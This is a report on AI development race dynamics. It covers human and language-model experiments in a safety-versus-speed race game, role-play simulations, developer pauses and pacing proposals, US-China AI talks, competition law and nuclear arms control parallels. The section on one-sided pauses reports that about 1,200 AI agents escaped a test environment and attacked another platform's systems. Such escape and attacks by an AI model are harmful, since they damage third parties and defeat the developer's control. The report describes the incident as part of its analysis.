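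## Experiments with people and language models

The leaders of rival AI developers may never answer such a survey, but researchers can watch other people compete for money in a simplified race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their game is relevant to equally strong developers because both players start level and have the same options.

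Each player runs a company and chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round, without seeing the rival's choice for that round. Safe development moves the company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more immediately. If only one company develops unsafely, it earns 2.4 units in that round and its rival earns 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units, and the companies split the prize if they tie.

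The danger is a setback that wipes out everything a company has earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied company can suffer one, and the chance depends on how often that company developed unsafely. If the maximum risk is 60% and a company was unsafe in half its rounds, its chance of a setback is 30%. One company's setback doesn't harm the other, and a company can avoid the danger by losing, which would not protect it in a shared catastrophe.

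Fernández Domingos and Han ran the game with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. If each company sticks to one kind of development throughout, their formulas give these average earnings.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Confidence in the rival needed to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | no amount is enough |
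| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3% |

The first version is a deadlock and the other two are stag hunts. But companies can also change course during the race. Against a rival that is always safe, a company that is unsafe just once will win by half a step at very little risk. With a maximum risk of 60% and nine rounds, it can expect about 103 units instead of 59. The same temptation to cut corners slightly undermines precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Restraint therefore needs some threat of retaliation. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable one was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. At the two lower risk levels, the stable outcome was for both companies to develop unsafely.

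### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 based on their results. The prize of 100 units was worth £2. Players saw each other's past choices and progress but could not negotiate or sign an agreement within the game.

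From the second round onwards, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the two higher levels and expected more safe play at 90%, but they found practically no difference. That is surprising, because the confidence a player needs to play safe falls from 68% when the maximum risk is 60% to 3% when it is 90%. Many players may have misjudged the odds, or simply wanted to win.

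The difference between 10% and the higher risk levels is also uncertain. The researchers added the 10% version later, after people had not behaved as their model predicted. In that version, 69% of players came from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% level. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

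Players responded more clearly to each other. The odds that a player would act unsafely were about 2.3 times as high if their rival had just done so. The researchers devised the analysis behind this figure after their planned comparisons had found nothing. The effect was weaker and less certain in their planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others.

The effect of being ahead or behind is harder to establish than the title suggests. The planned analysis implies these chances of an unsafe choice for a person with average risk preferences facing average levels of risk.

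| What both players did last round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Both unsafe | 54% | 61% | 68% |

When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, as the title says, but when both had just been unsafe, the one who was ahead was more likely to stay unsafe. The second pattern may partly reflect who gets ahead, since a player can take the lead only by being unsafe more often than the rival. None of the estimates for race position in this analysis was statistically significant at the usual level. In the later analysis, the effect of falling behind after safe play was barely significant in one version and not significant in another.

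Level players fall in the middle of both rows, but this is little evidence for or against the theoretical prediction that equals race hardest. The analysis assumes that each extra step of lead changes behaviour in the same direction, so it could not detect a peak in racing among level players. In the experiment, people who started with identical prospects acted unsafely more than half the time, even when mutual safety would have paid both of them far more.

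### Whether cautious players were safer

Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin tosses. The most cautious choice paid 28 units whichever way the coin landed, and the boldest paid either 2 or 70. More cautious participants should have been more willing to play safe in the race. At a maximum risk of 60%, a risk-neutral player needs to be 68% confident that the rival will play safe before doing the same, but a player with square-root utility over the winnings needs to be only 23% confident.

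In the experiment, the choice of coin toss did not predict safe play. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) examined the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found a correlation of −0.015 between boldness and unsafe choices, which is practically zero. Whichever coin toss people had chosen, they made unsafe choices between 49% and 62% of the time on average. People with different attitudes to risk tended to follow somewhat different sequences of moves, but this didn't make one group safer overall.

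This result counts against the idea that people who dislike gambles will generally hold back in a race. It is weaker evidence about the choice between a sure share and an even chance of everything, because players in the game never face that choice. If two companies race equally hard, they tie and split the prize. The risk they face is of setbacks, and neither can secure a share by agreement before the race starts.

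### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. They compared seven models with people over the first five rounds, using 60 records of play from each model. People played unsafely 56% of the time. Among the models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate at 17%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human rate at 54%, and three of Google's Gemini Flash models ranged from 73% to 83%.

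Pham and colleagues use the phrase "extreme policies" in their subtitle, apparently to mean that each model kept to a narrow range of behaviour, often near one end of the scale. They sorted the records of people and models into eleven recurring patterns. People showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns 95% of the time and Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two.

A model with a narrow policy can still respond to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, which broadly fits the payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash always chose it at 10% but only 54% of the time at 90%. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at all three risk levels. Averages can obscure such differences. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate of unsafe choices was almost the same as people's, but about half of its records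 fitted none of the eleven patterns.

The models' choices are weak evidence about human rivals because small changes in the instructions could change those choices greatly. Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive had a particular attitude to risk, on a six-step scale from cautious to bold. Moving from the cautious end to the bold end raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models therefore showed the expected link between caution and safety, although people's own caution had no such effect. An experimenter who used models in place of people could have found strong support for the risk-aversion argument just by describing the players as cautious.

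It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed in some cases when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters. Stronger models may do better, but the researchers did not report the same test for the seven they compared with people.

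The models also had no money at stake and no board to satisfy, and they played against copies of themselves, which are much more alike than two human rivals.

### Caution in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Economists and psychologists have a longer record of measuring people's attitudes to risk and then having them play a prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. The results conflict even on whether risk-averse people cooperate more or less.

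Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis (2002), in *Accounting for risk aversion in repeated prisoners' dilemma games*, found that risk-averse players reached cooperative outcomes less often. They also made future rounds worth less, either by shrinking the profits by a known amount or by adding a chance that the game would end. Even when the average loss was the same, the most risk-averse players chose the uncooperative strategy more often when the game might end. This is a problem for the idea that repeated dealings will keep AI developers cooperating, since neither side would know how many rounds remained before the milestone. Risk aversion could then lead a developer to give less weight to the rewards of future cooperation.

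Glöckner and Hilbig (2012), in *Risk is relative*, suggested that caution can favor either cooperating or cheating, depending on what players expect. If most players cheat, cooperating is riskier because a cooperative player may be exploited. Cheating is the riskier choice when most players cooperate, since it brings one high payment but may provoke retaliation, while continued cooperation brings the same good payment every round.

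The first experiment tested this with 96 students at the University of Bonn, who played 20 rounds with one partner and 20 with another. Each player earned 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 300 and the partner 50. People cooperated about 70% of the time in the first 20 rounds, and the more risk-averse ones cooperated somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.21. This link appeared only when players expected their partner to cooperate.

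In a second experiment, with 73 students, Glöckner and Hilbig kept the 300 and 50 but changed the other payments.

| | Friendly version | Hostile version |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets if both cooperate | 285 | 185 |
| Each gets if both cheat | 60 | 160 |
| One-round gain from cheating a cooperative partner | 15 | 115 |
| Share of choices that were cooperative | 80% | 28% |
| Correlation between risk aversion and cooperation | 0.41 | −0.03 |

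In the friendly version, risk-averse students clearly cooperated more. In the hostile version, risk aversion made no difference on average. The samples were small, and the difference between the two correlations was significant only on a test that assumed its direction in advance. Still, the explanation fits the earlier studies that Glöckner and Hilbig reviewed. Three of those studies found negative links between risk aversion and cooperation, two of which were not statistically significant. All three used games in which people cooperated between 31% and 53% of the time.

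If Glöckner and Hilbig are right, caution helps preserve existing cooperation but does little to start it. Two risk-averse developers that expect each other to race could be just as likely to race as bolder ones. The effect also depends on future rounds in which a partner can retaliate. In the first experiment, risk aversion mattered mostly in the middle of the game and much less near the end. A developer close to a decisive milestone is in a similar position to a player near the end of the game.

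These studies measure a general dislike of gambles, which may differ from diminishing utility. *The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas* separates the two. Its theoretical analysis implies that both should make cooperation easier when a game has no known end. In its experiment, risk aversion promoted cooperation, but there was no evidence that more sharply diminishing utility did. This result counts somewhat against an argument that relies on diminishing utility, though it fits Buchak's account of risk aversion.

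Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 survey of repeated prisoner's dilemmas by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, which found that people's measured attitudes to risk usually only weakly predicted whether they chose cooperative strategies. Together, the experiments give some reason to expect cautious rivals to cooperate when cheating gains little, retaliation is likely, and each side already trusts the other, but no reason to expect it in general.

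### Role-playing the race

The players in these laboratory games could not negotiate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which negotiation is a large part. Four teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they invest in AI research and choose other actions, such as treaties, spying and military threats. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice.

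The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies and think tanks, university students, and people training for careers in AI safety. In at least ten games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance. The players were therefore closer to real decision-makers than most experimental subjects are, but more worried about AI than most people.

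Races were common, and the companies almost always raced when research was public. Rival governments often opened talks near the end of a game, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it intended to comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder when the parties had put more effort into verification.

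In almost every game, the facilitator also gave any team about to deploy the most advanced AI an explicit chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. This is striking because most players knew about the dangers, though the rules may have encouraged them to deploy. Teams often reached this stage on the final turn, when waiting would leave them little or no time to benefit from a safer system. The players also didn't have to live with the consequences of deploying, as real developers would.

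The games give mixed evidence about parity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that large gaps in military or cyber power between the American and Chinese sides were destabilising. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, as Fearon's account of preventive war would predict. But when several teams reached the most advanced AI together, each had to roll separately for safety, and a single failure was enough to cause a bad outcome. If each of two systems had a 20% chance of being unsafe, there would be a 36% chance that at least one failed.

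The game is a poor guide to how often races would occur in reality. Its designers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they gave each team its own conditions for victory. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the study. They filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games and describe most patterns with words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts. Nobody varied one rule while keeping the others fixed, so the games can't show whether parity, secrecy or the players' personalities caused a race.

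Such games are more useful for finding moves that a two-by-two table leaves out. Players stole each other's research, brought companies under state control and attacked chip supplies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that an agreement should guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. That guarantee would make losing the race less terrible, and so reduce the need to win, without requiring the race to end in a tie.

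### Small prizes and survivable losses

The paid experiments used stakes far too small to test how people value half of an enormous prize. Suppose a player has £10,000 in savings and square-root utility over everything they own. Half of the £2 prize in the race experiment is then worth 0.50001 times as much to them as the whole prize. They would behave almost exactly like a risk-neutral player in the experiment, but might be very cautious if all their wealth were at stake. The same applies to the Bonn students in Glöckner and Hilbig's first experiment, who earned between €9.20 and €14.80.

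The participants were also students and online workers who decided alone and didn't answer to investors or voters. Those in the race experiment started level, so they had no earlier lead to defend, unlike a country whose rival has just caught up.

No experiment can expose people to extinction, and in this race game the worst outcome was losing a few pounds. Researchers could still test a choice closer to the one two equal developers face. They could make a setback wipe out both players' earnings, and settle ties with a coin toss so that equal racers had an even chance of winning everything or nothing. They could also let players agree on a guaranteed split before the race, with and without a way to enforce it. Comparing the two versions would distinguish people who refuse a sure share from those who want one but don't trust the other player to keep the deal.

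## What rival developers and governments have done

Nobody has offered the leading AI developers a guaranteed half of the prize, so their conduct can't show directly whether they would accept it. But some have paused work, said when they would stop, or asked governments to slow the whole industry, and they have usually given reasons.

### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

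Some of those changes were between two models from the same company. These four record holders from Epoch AI's list followed one another.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
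| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

A lead is often hard to tell from measurement error. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro overlaps those of the models before and after it. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-week lead amounts to about 2 points, less than the width of any interval in the table.

The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. China seems to be further behind in computing hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's chip industry was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Gan's model, a shortage of computing power makes a pause easier to monitor, because the weaker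 side needs longer to catch up in secret.

The real race also has more than two players. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep an agreement with each other and still lose to Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The risk-aversion argument is also about a prize that the loser can never win back, and nobody has won such a prize yet. A seven-week lead brings in customers. If AI systems began to build their own successors, a small lead might grow rather than disappear, and the race would look more like the one in the argument.

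Preferences also differ within each company. According to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Outsiders can't test these models, so Epoch's scores may not show which company is ahead.

### Promises that depend on a rival

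OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it worried about a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project with suitable values that came close to building AGI first. It suggested a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI cited shared danger as the reason for its promise to assist a rival. The promise applies only if the rival is both careful and ahead, which makes it hard to apply between equals. If two careful companies were equally close to AGI, it would be unclear which should assist the other. In 2026 OpenAI slowed some of its own work and agreed to admit outside evaluators, but it didn't stand aside for Anthropic.

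Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That condition makes sense for a company that fears losing. A company far ahead can pause for a while and keep its lead, but one level with its rival would fall behind. Goldstein and Salib argued that equals should race less, whereas this policy doesn't require an equal to pause at all. The policy is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's precautions are proportional to its lead and fall to zero at a tie.

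### Pauses that no rival joined

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its other development, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. The pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and began releasing Astra six days later. In late September, it paused training of its latest models after further incidents and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

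OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The danger was partly shared, but OpenAI also risked losses of its own because its agents had broken into another company's computers. In Tan's model, a loss that falls only on the leader can restrain it, but a disaster that would strike both sides anyway can't. The pauses fit that prediction, though they would also fit a sincere concern for others.

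On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) He said no incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted to improve the model's security and alignment first, and had moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to work such as security and monitoring. Smaller experiments continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

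Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was almost as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, so Anthropic was risking its place, and Google showed no sign of slowing down. Because of that risk, the delay is better evidence of concern about safety than a statement that carried no risk.

Even so, security work can serve either motive. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers so that thieves can't easily steal their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This protects the public from criminals, but it also protects Anthropic's lead by keeping competitors from copying its models. A company racing as hard as it could would want the same protection.

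One-sided pauses like these show that a company sometimes considers a delay worthwhile without an agreement, but they can't show whether two rivals would keep one.

Another of Anthropic's rules better shows how much its restraint depends on other companies. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to accept it too. One would expect this from a company that prefers mutual restraint to racing but doesn't want to be exploited. This also fits the earlier contest model, in which a small cut in effort needs little enforcement and a large one needs much more.

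### A slowdown for everyone

Two months before announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two main reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly controlled agents could do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

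The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a three-step plan. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators access similar to its own employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for anyone else.

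Amodei wants a slowdown mainly because of the shared danger, but fear of losing limits how far he will go. He wrote that if careful companies didn't build the technology, it could end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He therefore wants tighter restrictions on China's access to chips along with a slowdown at home. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Someone who believes this has less reason to want a halt than someone who thinks each new system carries a fixed chance of disaster.

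OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would slow releases while the race continued, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

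Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic about an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he implied it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. On that view, each company's own interests are enough to make it careful. This may be true of dangers that would damage the company's business, but it is less convincing for a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

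Altman's promise to admit evaluators is the closest thing in these events to mutual restraint, since both companies accepted the same burden. But it doesn't slow either company, and the access has reportedly fallen short. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not showing evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. Equal rivals have particular reason to protect it, because a leaked method could decide which of them leads.

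Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's restraint might reasonably discount a report from an evaluator that Anthropic pays.

By the end of November, both companies were asking for more than voluntary measures. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure everyone complied, but Congress had not passed one eleven weeks after his September essay.

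Reputation and competitive advantage are also plausible motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale raised $81.3 billion on 19 November. A leading developer can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, although this doesn't explain why Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest competitor, agreed.

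Amodei openly relies on reputation to influence rival companies. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company can lead its rivals to be more careful without an agreement. This works for practices that attract good employees, but it would work less well for a long pause, which might drive away people who came to build things.

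Public statements don't prove motive, because an executive could publish the same essay out of fear of catastrophe, to protect a lead, or to look responsible before a share sale. But none of these executives proposed dividing the winnings, as the joint laboratory would, or said anything to suggest that they would prefer a sure half to an even chance of everything.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

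In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

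The terms don't limit how fast either country may develop AI. If an American company's runaway agents attacked Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this kind of case. A quick, believable explanation through an incident channel could prevent retaliation even while both countries kept racing. The stated reason for the arrangement is shared danger, and it needs both sides, but neither has to give up any advantage.

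In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they would go on competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a more detailed agenda in which the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them failed to report.

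Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would also be hard to check, since a foreign observer can't see whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

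At the same summit, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it could rent in other countries. The two governments scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

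Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks, which suggests that parity wasn't the reason the Americans took part. Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. His account fits the modest terms, since a country that believes it is ahead can talk at little risk but has little reason to accept equality.

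### Whether restraint hands victory to a rival

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares these remarks with the model by Roussel and colleagues, where they correspond to the maximum value of the winner's advantage. With the numbers given earlier, raising that advantage from 0.7 to 1 means a catastrophe must be twice as bad before two equal states can sustain a pause. A government that talks this way may be stating its real preferences or trying to get better terms.

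The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described Amodei's proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reaction is understandable, since Amodei also wants stricter chip controls, and the side that is behind will be reluctant to accept restraint if the terms are meant to keep it behind.

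If Congress required a wait of 60 to 90 days in every generation of models and China continued at its present speed, the average American lead of seven months would run out in the third or fourth generation. This assumes that each wait would delay American progress by its full length, which is pessimistic because developers could do other work during the wait. Chinese companies also learn partly from American models, so slowing American developers might slow Chinese ones too.

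Amodei and thezvi both think the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But Amodei describes a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He makes much the same argument as Trump, but disagrees with him about how much delay the lead allows.

The argument is stronger for companies, since the gaps between them are measured in weeks. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result. As many of the models predict, the company that was behind cut corners, and self-regulation didn't stop it.

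Other critics have the opposite worry, that restraint would help the companies proposing it win. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small developers, unlike large ones, couldn't absorb the fixed costs of audits. A two-player model can't represent this objection because it has no third party to exclude. But the chance to exclude smaller rivals gives equally strong leaders another reason to cooperate, unrelated to safety or risk aversion.

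### What competition law allows

Amodei and Altman couldn't simply agree between themselves to limit how fast they develop AI, because the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits.

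Existing antitrust exceptions help only a little. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection to companies that do research together, so it suits a joint laboratory better than a promise to do less research. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the companies have nobody to ask for a similar waiver in Europe. European regulators have also punished agreements to hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

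*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Some suspicion is reasonable, because two equally strong companies would save a great deal of money by slowing down together. No executive could safely give that reason in public, since it would be evidence of a cartel. Executives may therefore care about cost even though they speak only of danger.

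Competition law also affects whether an agreement would last. American companies may generally copy each other's public decisions as long as they don't agree to do so, so OpenAI could match Anthropic's promise about evaluators. But a contract with penalties for going too fast would be legally dangerous, and penalties are what equal rivals would need most. A statute could impose the same limits on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without an agreement among them, but it wouldn't bind a developer in China.

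### Equality and inspection in nuclear arms control

Amodei proposes the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. The superpowers' earlier proposals provide a rough check on whether they reached agreement after becoming equally strong.

| Year | Nuclear balance | American-backed proposal | Soviet response |
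|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | American monopoly | International control of atomic energy | Refused |
| 1963 | United States far ahead | Ban on tests in the air, in space and under water | Agreed |
| 1964 | United States far ahead | Freeze on the number of missiles and bombers | Refused |
| 1972 | Roughly equal | Limits on missile launchers and missile defences | Agreed |

The Soviet Union refused a freeze that would have kept it behind, and accepted limits on its missiles once it had caught up. This supports the view that rough equality makes it easier to agree on limits on strength itself. The test ban didn't need equality, because it left both arsenals as they were. The incident channel between the United States and China likewise leaves the balance of power alone.

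Other things had changed besides equality. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to war over Cuba the year before they signed the test ban. By 1972, each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so shared danger could explain that year's agreement as well as parity could. The Soviet Union had also reached parity by building missiles as fast as it could for most of a decade. If AI developers have to be equal before they will agree to limits, the one that is behind has a reason to race until it catches up before negotiating.

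Whether the United States and the Soviet Union were equal in 1972 was also a matter of judgement. That year's arms agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, but the United States had roughly twice as many nuclear warheads on its long-range forces. Each government could tell its public that the terms were fair. Two AI developers with different strengths might reach a similar agreement if they could decide how to compare computing power with better algorithms.

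Verification largely determined what the superpowers could agree on. The 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. SALT limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, and the 1972 agreement didn't limit those. Both countries kept fitting more warheads to each missile.

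Limits on AI could have the same weakness. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Governments could count chips more easily, but developers could then compete by using each chip more efficiently. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1987. Evaluators inside AI companies have a similar task to those inspectors, but the terms the United States and China published in September don't provide for either country to inspect the other's developers.
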